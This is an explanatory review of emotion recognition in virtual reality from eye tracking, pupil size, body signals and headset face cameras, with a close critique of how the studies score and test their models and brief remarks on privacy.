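# Emotion recognition in virtual reality from eye tracking, body signals and facial expression, and what it means for privacy

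## What does it mean to recognise emotion in a virtual reality headset?

Emotion recognition in virtual reality means trying to infer how people feel from signals that sensors record while they wear a headset. The headset covers the eyes with a display and shows a filmed or computer-generated scene that shifts as the head turns, so the wearer seems to stand inside it. Some headsets contain cameras that track the eyes and parts of the face, and researchers often add a wristband or finger sensor to measure heartbeat and sweating. A computer model turns the recordings into a guess about how the wearer feels, such as tense, content or afraid.

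Guessing a headset wearer's emotions has practical uses. *Emotion Recognition in Adaptive Virtual Reality Settings* (Mousavi, Khaertdinov and colleagues, 2023) describes a trainee who practises handling complicated equipment on a virtual copy. The software could make the exercise easier when the trainee seems anxious or frustrated, and harder when the trainee seems bored. But the guess is also information about the trainee, who may never have meant to share it, which raises privacy questions.

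No instrument measures a feeling directly, so researchers usually check a system's guess against the person's own rating, called the self-report label. "Recognising emotion" therefore has a narrower meaning in this research than in ordinary speech. It means predicting, from the recordings, what people said about their own feelings.

### Arousal, valence and named emotions

Psychologists use "affect" as an umbrella term. *There is no happiness in positive affect* defines it to include moods such as irritability, emotions such as joy or anger, and simple pleasure and displeasure. Researchers describe affect in two main ways, by dimensions or by names.

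The psychologist James Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings around a circle that can be pictured as a compass. Valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels, runs from west to east, with pleasure in the east. Arousal, how activated a person feels, runs from south to north, with sleepiness in the south. Excitement is in the north-east, distress in the north-west, depression in the south-west and contentment in the south-east. Russell tested the scheme by asking 36 students to place eight such words around a circle so that opposite feelings faced each other. Ten of them produced exactly the predicted order, and most of the others came close. The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the eight categories, and the borders between categories were fuzzy. "Happy" fell almost due east, "delighted" a little further towards the north-east, and "excited" further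 still.

In Paul Ekman's account, emotions are separate kinds. His six basic emotions are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, and recognition studies often add a neutral state. Researchers still disagree about whether people everywhere share these six emotions and express them in the same way.

The choice between the two schemes affects which emotions a system can distinguish. Fear and anger sit close together on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and activated, so a model that returns only valence and arousal cannot distinguish them. A third dimension, dominance, or the sense of being in control, can separate them. *Enhancing emotion recognition in virtual reality* (Qu, Che and colleagues, 2025) puts anger at the high end of dominance and fear at the low end. Another option is to use Ekman's named emotions from the start, as in *Through the Eyes of Emotion* (Yang,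 Regmi and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had mostly chosen 360° films for their valence and arousal, and no such collection reliably produced all of Ekman's emotions, so the team showed ordinary film clips on a curved virtual screen instead.

Many studies ask participants to rate their emotions with the Self-Assessment Manikin, a questionnaire of cartoon figures. One row of figures runs from frowning to smiling (valence), one from drowsy to agitated (arousal) and one from small to large (dominance). Participants mark the figure in each row that fits, commonly on a nine-point scale. In *Measuring emotion* (1994), Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang compared these three quick ratings with an older method that needs 18. The two methods agreed closely on valence and arousal but differed on dominance. The Manikin's weakness is that people fill it in afterwards, from memory, and one mark per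 row has to summarise everything they felt during the experience.

### Why researchers use virtual reality, and what interaction adds

To study an emotion such as fear in a laboratory, researchers first have to evoke it. Marín-Morales, Llinares and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Recognition in Immersive Virtual Reality*, review the case for doing this with a headset. Wearers feel a sense of "being there", called presence, and tend to react as they would in a real place. The experimenter keeps full control and can cheaply change one feature of a scene while holding the rest constant. But the match with reality is imperfect. When Marín-Morales and other researchers compared a real museum with a virtual copy, visitors' ratings of their feelings did not differ between the two, but their brain activity did.

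VR scenes are broadly either 360° videos, which the viewer can look around but not change, or 3D environments, where the wearer can move about and, if the designers allow it, pick things up. Kuang, Mayer and colleagues (2026) measured how interaction affects emotion in *Understanding the Effects of Interaction on Emotional Experiences in VR*. They built six scenes that together cover all four quadrants of Russell's circle, including a room of puppies, a dim tunnel, a prison cell and an attic where a shouting man bursts in with a gun. Each scene had a passive version, in which people could only move around and watch, and an interactive one, in which they could pet the puppies, pick up a torch in the tunnel or hold up a riot shield against the gunman. Each of the 84 participants went through all six scenes, half in the interactive versions and half in the passive ones.

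The effect of interaction on valence and arousal varied by scene. Average valence in the puppy room was 7.95 with interaction and 7.12 without. In the tunnel, arousal was lower with a torch than without one, at 4.10 against 5.02. Facing the gunman, people reported arousal of about 6.8 with or without a shield. The effect on dominance was more consistent. The interactive group gave higher average dominance ratings in every scene, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the gunman's attic.

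Two things complicate the comparison. People stayed longer when they had something to do (134 seconds on average with the puppies, against 50), so longer exposure may explain part of any difference. Different people also saw the two versions, so differences between the groups could explain, for example, some of the estimated nine beats per minute by which heart rate was lower with interaction.

The dominance result matters for recognition because many studies leave dominance out of their labels. Alghoul, Faisal and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Introducing WARM-VR* because the literature seldom uses it. A model trained on such labels cannot represent changes in dominance, which were the most reliable effect of interaction.

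### One study from start to finish

Qu and colleagues followed the usual sequence. They began with 20 virtual reality videos, had ten volunteers rate them, and kept the ten videos that produced the clearest differences in feeling, including a roller coaster, a beach, a forest and a ruined post-war town. Then 38 new participants came to the laboratory, put on a headset and attached a sensor to a finger.

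In *Unpacking the process of watching a 360-degree video* (2026), the researcher first adjusted the headset to the distance between the participant's eyes and calibrated the eye tracker. Participants practised with red cubes that turned green when they looked at them, then did two short activities that gave baseline readings. The baseline matters because one person's resting heart rate or skin conductance can equal another's under stress.

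Qu and colleagues' participants watched the ten videos in random order. The headset recorded where they looked, how wide their pupils were and how often they blinked, while the finger sensor recorded electrodermal activity, the changes in skin conductance caused by sweating. After each video, participants filled in the Self-Assessment Manikin, a 12-item emotion scale and a questionnaire on presence, then rested briefly. Each session took no more than an hour, and the experiment produced 366 usable recordings.

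Researchers cut recordings several minutes long into shorter windows and treat each window as one example. This gives the model more examples to learn from, and short windows also suit a system that has to respond while the person is still in the scene. There is no standard length. Yang and colleagues used windows of at most two seconds, while Alghoul and colleagues, who used pulse data from the wrist, chose 60 seconds.

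Every window then needs a label, and the final score doesn't show how researchers chose it. Alghoul and colleagues asked for one rating per six-minute session and gave it to every window in that session. If someone spent the first two minutes on a virtual beach still worrying about the preceding test and then relaxed, the windows from those two minutes would be wrongly labelled "relaxed". To avoid this, *CEAP-360VR* (2021), a dataset of 32 people watching eight short 360° clips, had participants rate valence and arousal continuously with a joystick as they watched. Yang and colleagues had people replay each clip, mark the stretches where they had felt something, and rate the intensity from 1 to 10.

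Researchers also have to convert ratings into categories. Alghoul and colleagues called any score above 5 "high" and the rest "low", while *FEEL* (2026), a later analysis of the joystick data, split the ratings at their overall average. During an arithmetic task that Alghoul and colleagues designed to cause stress, average valence was 5.66 in one group of participants and 5.15 in the other. With a cutoff of 5, an average rating during the stress task would therefore count as "high valence".

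The last step is training, in which the model receives windows with their labels and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then run it on windows they held back from training and count how often it is right.

### How to read a score

Counting right answers can flatter a useless model. Suppose a test contains 100 windows, 90 of them "calm" and 10 "excited", and a model answers "calm" every time. The common measures treat it very differently:

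| Measure | What it is | Score for always answering "calm" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows the model gets right | 90% |
| Sensitivity | Share of the excited windows it catches | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of the calm windows it correctly leaves as calm | 100% |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores of the two classes | 0.47 |
| Weighted F1 | The same average, but larger classes count for more | 0.85 |
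| AUC | Chance that a random excited window gets a higher "excited" score than a random calm one | 0.5 |

For one class, precision is the share of the model's answers of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's windows that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For "calm", precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.95. For "excited", the model finds nothing, so F1 is 0. The plain average of the two, called macro F1, is 0.47. Weighting them 90 to 10 gives 0.85, which looks good, so it matters which version a paper reports. Yang and colleagues report weighted F1, while Alghoul and colleagues report macro F1 as their average.

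The AUC of 0.5 follows because the model gives every window the same score, which leaves the ranking to luck.

Any score needs to be compared with the chance level, which is the score a model could get without learning anything. When classes are equally common, chance accuracy is 50% for two classes, 25% for the four quadrants of the circle and 12.5% for eight emotions. When the classes are unequal, accuracy should be compared with the share of the most common class, here 90%. Macro-F1 has no fixed chance level either, and guessing by coin toss on these 100 windows would score about 0.40.

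Results from Alghoul and colleagues show that choosing a model by accuracy can mean picking the worse one. They trained nine models to tell high from low valence. The most accurate, at 0.70, had an F1 of 0.80 on high-valence windows but only 0.38 on low-valence ones, and an AUC of 0.59. A simpler model with an accuracy of 0.69 had an F1 of 0.50 on low-valence windows and an AUC of 0.69.

### Three kinds of test

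A score also depends on which recordings the researchers hold back, and studies of this subject use three kinds of test.

The easiest test uses new windows of data from people the model was trained on. Qu and colleagues randomly put 80% of their data into training and 20% into the test. They balanced the emotion categories but did not separate the participants, so data from one person could appear in both sets. A model can then do better on the test because it has learned that person's habits.

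A subject-independent test evaluates a model on people whose data was not used in training. Alghoul and colleagues divided their participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Yang and colleagues did the same with 20 people, using 16 for training and 4 for testing in each round. They also tried adapting the model to each new person with the first tenth of that person's recordings. A product could reasonably do this, but the model has then been trained on some of that person's data, so the result belongs with those for people included in training.

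Even a strict test on new people usually reuses the scenes from training. All 20 of those participants watched the same 14 clips, so a model could do well partly by picking up traces of the clip, such as its brightness, instead of signs of the feeling. The hardest test therefore uses both new people and new scenes. Yang and colleagues collected data for such a test by showing 14 different clips to six more participants. These conditions are normal outside the laboratory, where a model's makers will not have seen the wearer or most of what the wearer chooses to watch.

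## What do eye movements and pupils reveal about emotion?

Many headsets already contain cameras that film the wearer's eyes, so eye tracking needs little extra equipment. The recordings carry information about emotion, mostly about arousal. They also change with the brightness of the picture, mental effort and what the film shows, so a model can score well by picking up any of these instead of emotion.

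### How a headset tracks the eye

Small lamps around the headset's lenses shine infrared light on each eye while a camera films it from a few centimetres away. People cannot see infrared, so the lamps don't distract the wearer or make the pupils shrink. In the image, the pupil is a dark disc, and each lamp leaves a bright dot where its light bounces off the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts much more than the dots do, so the gap between them shows which way the eye is pointing. Ordinary webcams can track eyes too, but according to *Emotion Recognition Using Eye-Tracking* (Lim, Mountstephens and Teo, 2020), they are much less accurate than infrared trackers and work badly or not at all in low light.

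Eyes differ in shape, so the wearer first looks at a series of markers whose positions the software knows. The software uses these to work out which gap corresponds to which gaze direction for that person. It also has to find the pupil in every image, usually with a small neural network. RITnet, one of the networks covered in the survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), takes up less than a megabyte and can outline the parts of the eye in 300 images a second. On a standard collection of eye images, its outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 95.3% on average.

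The tracker's outputs differ in what they measure and in what can disturb them:

| Output | What it is | What changes it apart from emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Where the eye is pointing, many times a second | Where the interesting things in the scene are |
| Fixation | A short pause while the eye takes something in | How complicated that thing is |
| Saccade | A quick jump from one fixation to the next | How far apart things are |
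| Blink | The eyelid closing and reopening | Mental effort, dry eyes |
| Pupil diameter | The width of the pupil, in millimetres | Brightness, mental effort |
| Periocular video | Close-up film of the eye, lids, brows and nearby skin | The shape of the face, how the headset sits |

Headset makers commonly don't give outside apps access to raw eye images. Yang and colleagues used a Vive Pro Eye, which has a built-in eye tracker, but getting the images out required a separate licence. They therefore added a second tracker with two infrared cameras, each taking 120 images a second at 400 by 400 pixels.

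Researchers have traditionally reduced an eye recording to a few dozen summary numbers, such as average fixation length or blinks per minute. The eSEE-d dataset has 28 of these features, from 48 people who watched ten emotional videos. *MVRS* (2025) reports that a neural network using only these features separated positive valence from everything else with 92% accuracy, and low arousal from medium arousal with 81%. Both tasks had only two classes, and the second excluded high arousal.

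### Why emotion and light change the pupil

The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, contains two opposing muscles. One circles the pupil and narrows it, and the other runs outwards like the spokes of a wheel and widens it.

When a door slams behind someone in a virtual corridor, the locus coeruleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that helps keep the brain alert, becomes more active. Nerve signals pass down into the upper spinal cord, out to a relay point in the neck and up to the eye, where nerve endings release noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that makes the spoke muscle contract. Meanwhile, the brain weakens the signal that keeps the drawstring muscle tight. Both changes widen the pupil. The nerves to the spoke muscle belong to the sympathetic nervous system, which also speeds up the heart and makes the palms sweat.

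This route works the same way whether the excitement is pleasant or unpleasant, so pupil size should follow arousal and reveal little about valence. Measurements by Yang and colleagues fit arousal better than valence. After they corrected for brightness, pupils were wider on average during surprise, happiness, anger, disgust and fear than during sadness or a neutral state. Since this group includes both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, a model can't tell from a wide pupil whether someone is delighted or terrified. Some papers do link pupil size to valence. Lim and colleagues write that the pupil grows when a person has a positive feeling, and Qu and colleagues cite work linking positive emotions to wider pupils and negative ones to narrower pupils.

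Light acts mainly through the drawstring muscle, which contracts when more light reaches the retina. The pupil's width can change by several millimetres between a dark room and bright sun, whereas emotion usually changes it by a fraction of a millimetre. A scene's brightness also tends to go with its mood. Qu and colleagues cite research on scene design in which frightening scenes often use dark colours and joyful ones bright colours. A dim tunnel would therefore widen a wearer's pupils even if they felt nothing.

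A headset offers an unusual advantage here, since nearly all the light reaching the eye comes from a display whose contents the researchers know. Yang and colleagues treat the measured pupil diameter as a sum of two parts, one due to light and one due to emotion:

- measured diameter = light part + emotion part
- light part = *a* × brightness of the video frame + *b*

For each participant, the researchers fit a straight line relating pupil diameter to frame brightness, which gives the coefficients *a* and *b*. They then subtract the part of the diameter attributed to light and treat the remainder as the effect of emotion.

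This simple method has three weaknesses. If the frightening clips are also the dark ones, the fitted line counts some of the effect of fear as an effect of darkness, and the subtraction removes it. Each frame also gets a single brightness value, although the wearer may be looking at its one bright corner. That value comes from the "V" in the HSV colour scheme, which is the highest of a pixel's red, green and blue levels, so a deep blue counts as bright as white.

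The remainder also contains everything else that moves the pupil, so it can be interpreted in many ways. Yang and colleagues show this with a clip from the film *Still Alice*, in which a woman with early Alzheimer's disease cannot find the bathroom in her beach house. One viewer's corrected pupil trace had four peaks. Three came at happy moments, such as the husband's arrival. The fourth came when the woman grew distressed, which the researchers had not expected because sadness usually narrows the pupil. They suggest that the viewer felt empathy. Six dips in the trace also matched sad moments. But if sadness can narrow the pupil and empathy with a sad person can widen it, almost any trace would count as a match. The average trace across viewers looked similar, which is some evidence that the pattern is real, but leftover brightness effects would also produce this similarity because everyone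 saw the same frames.

### Mental effort widens the pupil too

Thinking hard widens the pupils much as excitement does. In *VR-FOCUS*, a University of East Anglia study led by Jordan Tsigarides, 84 people, half of them healthy and half with chronic muscle or joint pain, did a memory exercise in a headset that tracked their eyes. In the exercise, called the N-back task, people see a sequence of items and judge whether the current one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Their pupils widened and they blinked more often as the difficulty rose from a baseline to one step back and eventually to four.

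The team then tested whether a model could tell the one-step task from the four-step task. Models given summary numbers for pupils and blinks barely beat guessing, at 51% to 60%. Models that used the pupil's changes over time reached 81% to 87% in the healthy group, but only 60% to 66% in the group with chronic pain. In the version published in *Scientific Reports*, the best result for healthy volunteers was 88%, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Unlocking personalised relief for chronic pain with VR* (2026). The researchers concluded that such systems may need calibrating for each person. The gap between summaries and time series also matters for emotion research, since many emotion models still start from averages.

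Remembering items from four steps back is hard enough to be stressful, so some of the pupil widening may come from frustration rather than mental effort. *VR-FOCUS* cannot separate the two any better than an emotion study can.

Sound alone can also widen the pupil. In *Identification of Language-Induced Mental Load from Eye Behaviors in Virtual Reality*, people stood in a virtual phone booth and listened to speech in their own language and in foreign ones. As their mental load grew, their pupils widened by 0.118 mm on average, although what they saw had not changed. They also made fewer fixations and tended to stare through surfaces, focusing about five centimetres farther away. Correcting for screen brightness would not have removed these effects.

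Effort is a harder problem for a product than brightness, because software can read the brightness of each frame but has no direct measure of how hard the wearer is thinking. A trainee concentrating on an unfamiliar machine and a trainee frightened of it may have equally wide pupils. Some developers deliberately treat such signals as signs of effort. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni, 2025) adapted a VR training exercise to the mental load estimated from eye and body signals. Whether a system interprets a wide pupil as fear or effort then depends on what its developers trained the model to predict.

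### VREED and the shape of a gaze path

Much of the work on recognizing emotion from the eyes in VR uses one public dataset, *VREED* (Tabbaa, Searle and colleagues, 2021). It contains recordings of 34 healthy people watching 12 scenes, each a 360° video lasting one to three minutes. Tabbaa, Searle and colleagues chose the scenes through focus groups and a pilot trial to cover all four quadrants of Russell's circle. The eye tracker recorded gaze and blinks 60 times a second, and other sensors recorded heart activity and skin conductance. Participants rated valence and arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin and rated named emotions.

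Tabbaa and colleagues reported that their preliminary models matched the best published results from outside headsets. In *Persistent Patterns in Eye Movements*, Niksa, Zare and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline for the eye data alone. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the processed eye features that come with VREED. The model classified the quadrant correctly 57.1% of the time, against about 25% for guessing.

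They then tried to improve on this with topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with shape. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Take the path of the left eye and keep every twentieth reading, which leaves about three points a second.
2. Plot the points. Make two further plots, one for horizontal and one for vertical position, in which each point combines a reading with two later ones. These capture how the gaze develops over time.
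3. Join any two points closer together than some distance, and gradually increase that distance. Separate points merge into clusters, and chains of points close into loops that later fill in.
4. Record the distance at which each cluster or loop appears and the distance at which it disappears. Those that last a long time reflect the real shape of the path, and those that vanish quickly are probably noise.
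5. Summarise these lifetimes in a few numbers, such as their average and maximum, and train a random forest on them.

This version scored 75.0%. It did best on pleasant, excited scenes (F1 of 0.84) and worst on unpleasant, calm ones (0.56). Adding the same kind of blink features did not help. The first step discards 19 of every 20 readings, which removes most of the quick saccades and leaves the broad route the gaze took around the scene.

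The two models were trained and tested on different sets of recordings, which weakens the comparison with the baseline. The processed features cover 312 recordings and the gaze paths 399. The test sets were also small. The topological model got 48 of 64 right, so its 75% accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

The way Niksa and colleagues split the data matters more. They pooled all 399 recordings and randomly assigned 64% to training, so recordings of the same person or the same scene could end up in both the training and test data. Each scene has about 33 recordings, of which about 21 would have gone into training. Each quadrant has between 99 and 102 recordings, almost exactly what three scenes and 34 viewers would produce, which suggests that the labels were assigned to scenes and not based on what each viewer felt. If so, a model could get the quadrant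 right just by recognising the scene from the gaze path. In a 360° video, that path depends heavily on the layout, since everyone tends to look where the action is. The 75% could therefore partly, or even mostly, measure scene recognition. Testing the model on scenes kept out of training would show whether it does.

VREED also serves for models that add skin signals, and Qu and colleagues report 85.52% on it with one of these.

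### Filming the skin around the eye

Yang and colleagues asked how much video of the eye region adds to gaze and pupil size. Their dataset covers 26 people aged 20 to 41 from a university community, and 28 film clips. The first 20 people watched one set of 14 clips and the other six watched a different set. Each set had two clips for each of seven classes (Ekman's six emotions and a neutral state). The team chose the clips with the strongest ratings from a collection that 113 people had rated in earlier research. The clips worked as intended, with participants' average intensity ratings ranging from 7.05 to 8.28 out of 10 across the six emotions.

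Three features of the study affect how to read its results. The researchers used only the part of each recording from the moment a participant rated the feeling at about 6 or higher, so weak feelings hardly appear. Surprise is scarce, with 279 seconds of labelled data in the first group against 4,067 for happiness. Everyone also saw the emotions in the same order, with fear last. This was meant to limit carry-over from one clip to the next, but it means that the effects of anything that changes during a session, such as tiredness, could be mistaken for effects of emotion.

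The model has two branches, both built on the transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input to weigh together. The first is a video transformer for the periocular images. To save computing power, the team cut the video from 120 frames a second to 10. They also flipped the right eye's images to line up with the left, and the network processes each eye separately. It relates patches within each frame, then relates the frames over time. The second branch is a time-series transformer that takes the two pupil diameters and the horizontal and vertical gaze direction, at 120 readings a second. Another transformer combines the outputs of the two branches, and a final layer assigns one of the seven classes.

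In the subject-independent test on the first group, with two-second windows, eye movement alone (gaze and pupils) gave a weighted F1 of 0.30, periocular video alone gave 0.45, and the two combined gave 0.52.

The eye-movement model's score of 0.30 is weak. It was right 31% of the time, and always answering "happiness" would be right about 25% of the time, because that is happiness's share of the labelled time. Longer windows raised the model's F1 to as much as 0.39 at 15 seconds, but video reached 0.45 with half a second. The gain from combining the two is less certain than it looks from the headline figures, because the combined model only tied with video alone at 1 and 1.5 seconds and did slightly worse at half a second.

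Yang and colleagues corrected for brightness in their pupil analysis, but they do not list that correction among the preparation steps for these models. The eye-movement branch could therefore respond to how bright a clip was, and so could the video branch, since the pupil is visible in the images.

### Which of these tests used new videos

The scores rise sharply once the model has adapted to each new person. The two "sessions" in these tests are sets of seven clips, one for each emotion. The last column of the table shows how new the test videos were.

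| Test | Eye movement | Periocular video | Both | Had the model met the test videos? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, no adaptation | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.52 | Yes, with other viewers |
| Adapted on the start of every recording ("same session") | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.84 | Yes, with other viewers and with this one |
| Adapted on one set of clips, tested on the other ("cross-session") | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.70 | Yes, with other viewers |
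| Six new people, a second set of 14 clips, five examples per emotion | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.62 | Only during adaptation, with this viewer |

All scores are weighted F1. The first row uses two-second windows and the next two use one-second windows.

The 0.84 is the easiest of these scores to explain without assuming that the model recognised emotion. The model adapted on the opening of a clip and was then tested on the rest of it, which mostly carried the same label, so it could have scored well by recognising the recording.

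The 0.70 is a score for new people watching videos the model had already encountered in training, after brief adaptation to each person. Yang and colleagues describe the videos as unseen, but that is true only of the adaptation step. Before it, the model had trained on 16 other people who had watched both sets of clips, including the set used in the test.

The average also hides large differences in accuracy. In a related test, the researchers published details for two participants. For one, the combined model was right 55% of the time when it adapted on one set of clips and 87% when they swapped the sets. For the other, the figures were 58% and 90%. The most common mistakes were confusing neutral with surprise and confusing anger, disgust and fear with one another. Anger and disgust tighten similar muscles around the eyes, and people often feel several of these emotions at once.

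Two of the team's further experiments hint at what the model uses. In one, they replaced each new person's own marking of when the emotion began with an estimate from the other 19 people, and assumed that every clip had produced the intended emotion. The scores hardly changed, at 0.85 within sessions and 0.71 across them. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are reliable. But the model may be learning what each clip is meant to make people feel, which would explain the result equally well.

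The other experiment varied the frame rate of the video. The cross-session score was 0.67 at two frames a second and 0.71 at twenty. One argument for filming the eye region is that it captures micro-expressions, facial movements that last a fraction of a second. Two frames a second would miss most of them, yet the score was only slightly lower, so the useful information probably lies in slower signals, such as the openness of the lids or the position of the brow.

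The last row of the table comes closest to ordinary use. The main training used the whole first group and included neither these six people nor their videos. The combined model scored 0.57 when given one example of each emotion from the new person and 0.62 when given five (surprise had at most two, because there was too little data). Periocular video alone scored 0.52 and 0.55. Eye movement alone was right 16% to 18% of the time, which is worse than always answering "anger", the most common emotion in that group at about 20% of the labelled time.

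Periocular video was still somewhat useful for people and clips that were both new to the main training, but gaze and pupil size on their own were not. The experiment cannot show how much of the drop from 0.84 comes from the new videos and how much from the new people, because both changed together and there were only six people. It also has no score without adaptation. The examples used for adaptation came from the same person watching the same new clips as the rest of the test, so the model had already been given some data from that person and those clips.

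The 111 GB of processed data that Yang and colleagues released labels every window with the person, emotion and session, so other researchers could run a cleaner test. They could train a model on 16 people watching one set of clips and test it, without adaptation, on the other four people watching the other set. Comparing that score with the 0.52 would show how much the original result depended on training and testing with the same films.

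## How is a face read when a headset covers half of it?

A headset hides most of the face above the mouth from a camera in the room, and periocular video, which films the area around the eyes, leaves out the mouth. Software that recognises expressions usually needs both halves of the face, so researchers have put cameras inside the headset to film the face at close range, or placed electrodes on the skin under the headset to record muscle activity.

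### Why ordinary expression recognition fails

Most of this work builds on the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed to describe every visible facial movement. It breaks expressions into numbered action units, such as unit 4, which lowers the brows, and unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips. Some pairs of emotions differ mainly in the units around the eyes and forehead. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, surprise and fear, and anger and disgust.

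*EmojiHeroVR* (Ortmann, Wang and Putzar, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on how covering the eyes affects expression recognition. Georgescu and colleagues trained a network on AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, and it correctly identified the expression in 59.03% of the test photographs. When they blacked out the upper half of each photograph, accuracy fell to 37.70%. Retraining on half-covered faces raised it to 49.23%. On another collection, a retrained network lost only 2.5 percentage points, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the photographs.

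Real headsets reduced accuracy more than black rectangles did. Nierula and colleagues filmed the lower faces of people wearing a headset and ran OpenFace 3, a ready-made expression tool, on the video. It picked the correct expression out of seven 16% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Networks the team had trained on photographs with simulated headsets did no better until the team also trained them on real headset recordings.

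Cameras inside a headset can film part of the face it covers, but only from a few centimetres away and at a steep angle. Deng, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Enhancing Facial Expression Recognition in Head-Mounted Displays with Synthetic Data*, measured how much accuracy a model trained on ordinary photographs loses under these conditions. They rendered 3D scans of faces from the front and from the viewpoint of a headset's cameras. On the frontal images, two networks trained on AffectNet did almost as well as on AffectNet's own photographs. From the headset's viewpoint, one network's accuracy fell by 39% and the other's by 44%. With wider lenses, the average drop was 61%.

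Training on images from real headset cameras would help, but few exist. The largest public collection with expression labels has about 4,000 images of 256 people, all from one camera layout. Deng and colleagues instead built a 3D face from each ordinary photograph, copied the wrinkles from the original pixels, and rendered the face from the camera positions of a given headset. Networks trained on these artificial views outperformed networks trained on existing collections.

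### From infrared images to 63 numbers

Meta's Quest Pro headset doesn't hand apps an emotion, or a picture of the face. It converts the camera images into blendshape coefficients, numbers that animate an avatar. An artist sculpts a neutral face and a set of variants, each showing one movement at its strongest, such as a fully dropped jaw. Software then mixes them:

- face = neutral face + *b*₁ × (variant 1 − neutral face) + *b*₂ × (variant 2 − neutral face) + …

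Each coefficient *b* runs from 0, for no movement, to 1, for the fullest movement a person can make. The Quest Pro returns 63 coefficients many times a second, and eight of them describe where the eyes point. *Meta-Guardian* (2025) gives a sample reading with 0.26 for lowering each brow, 0.08 and 0.06 for raising the left and right cheeks, and 0.02 for dropping the jaw. It interprets the lowered brows as a sign of concern or confusion.

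Few headsets measure these movements with cameras. According to Meta's developer documentation, the Quest 2, 3 and 3S estimate facial movements from microphone audio, so they would not detect a silent smile.

*REFA* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based system that the team built at Meta and first presented at a 2024 workshop. Like the Quest Pro, their headset has five infrared cameras. Each takes 30 images a second. Two film the eyes and brows, two the mouth, and one the skin between the brows. Because the cameras must fit inside the casing, they view the face at poor angles. On a scale where 1 means the camera faces the skin squarely, the eye region scored 0.51 and the mouth only 0.21.

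Training requires images with known coefficients, but nobody can accurately read the system's 53 coefficients, one for each facial movement, from an infrared close-up. The team therefore used software to work them out for 18,000 people. Each person held 60 expressions in front of a phone with a depth sensor, which gave the team a personal "rig", the 53 variants fitted to that person's face. The person then put on a headset with five extra, better-placed cameras and moved and spoke for about 40 minutes. A neural network estimated the coefficients behind each image, and a graphics program drew the face those coefficients would produce. The team used the difference between the drawing and the real image to correct the network.

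Labels made this way are noisy, and the first models trained on them produced muted faces. When someone raised their eyebrows fully, the avatar's eyebrows moved only slightly. The team added about 25 million synthetic images of 800 people, some with added beards or glasses, for which it knew the exact coefficients. Artists also listed the coefficients that should be high at the peak of simple expressions. The team then trained several models, combined the outputs of the best ones into new labels, and repeated the cycle until the results stopped improving after five or six rounds.

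The final model scored 0.70 for making the right coefficients rise far enough at the peak of an expression, up from 0.40 for the first model. However, its score for keeping coefficients low on a neutral face fell from 0.90 to 0.77. This tradeoff makes sense for a lively avatar, but it makes the coefficients less suitable for measuring emotion, because a resting face more often registers as moving. Zhang and colleagues also note that beards can hide the lips and that different mixtures of variants can produce nearly the same face.

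Sources disagree about how much of the brows such cameras capture. Zhang and colleagues assign cameras to the brows, but according to *BlendME* (2026), a study of brief facial movements recorded with the Quest Pro, the headset's casing blocks the view of them completely. On this account, a model estimates the headset's six brow coefficients from the skin around the eyes. The study also found brow-lowering values common to all emotions and attributed them to pressure from the headset. If this is right, some of the "concern" in the 0.26 reading could come from the headset resting on the wearer's forehead.

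Researchers partly make up for the covered half of the face by comparing each reading with the same person's resting face. *FRAME VR* (Sribabu, Rai and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a film that picks its next scene based on the viewer's signs of disgust. The researchers recorded ten seconds of the resting face before each film. They counted a nose wrinkle or raised upper lip as a strong reaction only if its reading was more than three standard deviations above the resting average. Even so, 57 of the 108 scene choices had no usable reading, in some cases because the scene was too short.

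### Matching emoji for points

The clearest test of whether an expression can be recognised from these numbers comes from EmojiHeroVR, a game Ortmann and colleagues modelled on Guitar Hero. Emoji slide towards the player, who has about one second to make the matching face. The team recruited 37 people, mostly students and staff at a university in Hamburg, and trained each of them for about ten minutes to make the faces for six emotions and a neutral face. While the participants played, the headset recorded its 63 coefficients and two webcams filmed them from the front and the side.

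For each emoji, the team then used its own expression software to pick the most convincing frame. Three students labelled that frame, and the team kept it only if at least two of them saw the intended emotion. About a quarter of the 2,590 attempts failed this check. On average, the students recognised only 51% to 57% of the attempts at anger, fear and disgust. Some balancing of the classes and a headset fault reduced the data further, leaving 1,727 sequences of coefficients in the database, EmoHeVRDB.

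In a second paper, *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users*, Ortmann, Wang and Putzar (2024) trained models to name the expression from the 63 numbers at a single moment. They used data from 21 people for training, eight for tuning and eight for testing. The best model was one of the simplest, a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results for each class. It was right 73.02% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. A neural network using the webcam images got 69.84%. The test had only 378 sets of numbers from eight people, so the three-point gap could easily be chance.

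Of the 54 happiness examples, 53 were classified correctly, but every model mistook at least 22 of the 54 anger examples for disgust. Anger and disgust involve similar facial movements, and the training data had only 66 examples of anger.

Combining coefficients and images raised accuracy to 80.42%, with the largest gain for fear. The two sources produce errors on different faces, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. But the images came from webcams pointed at the player, which someone wearing a headset at home is unlikely to have, so 73% is a better estimate of the headset's accuracy on its own.

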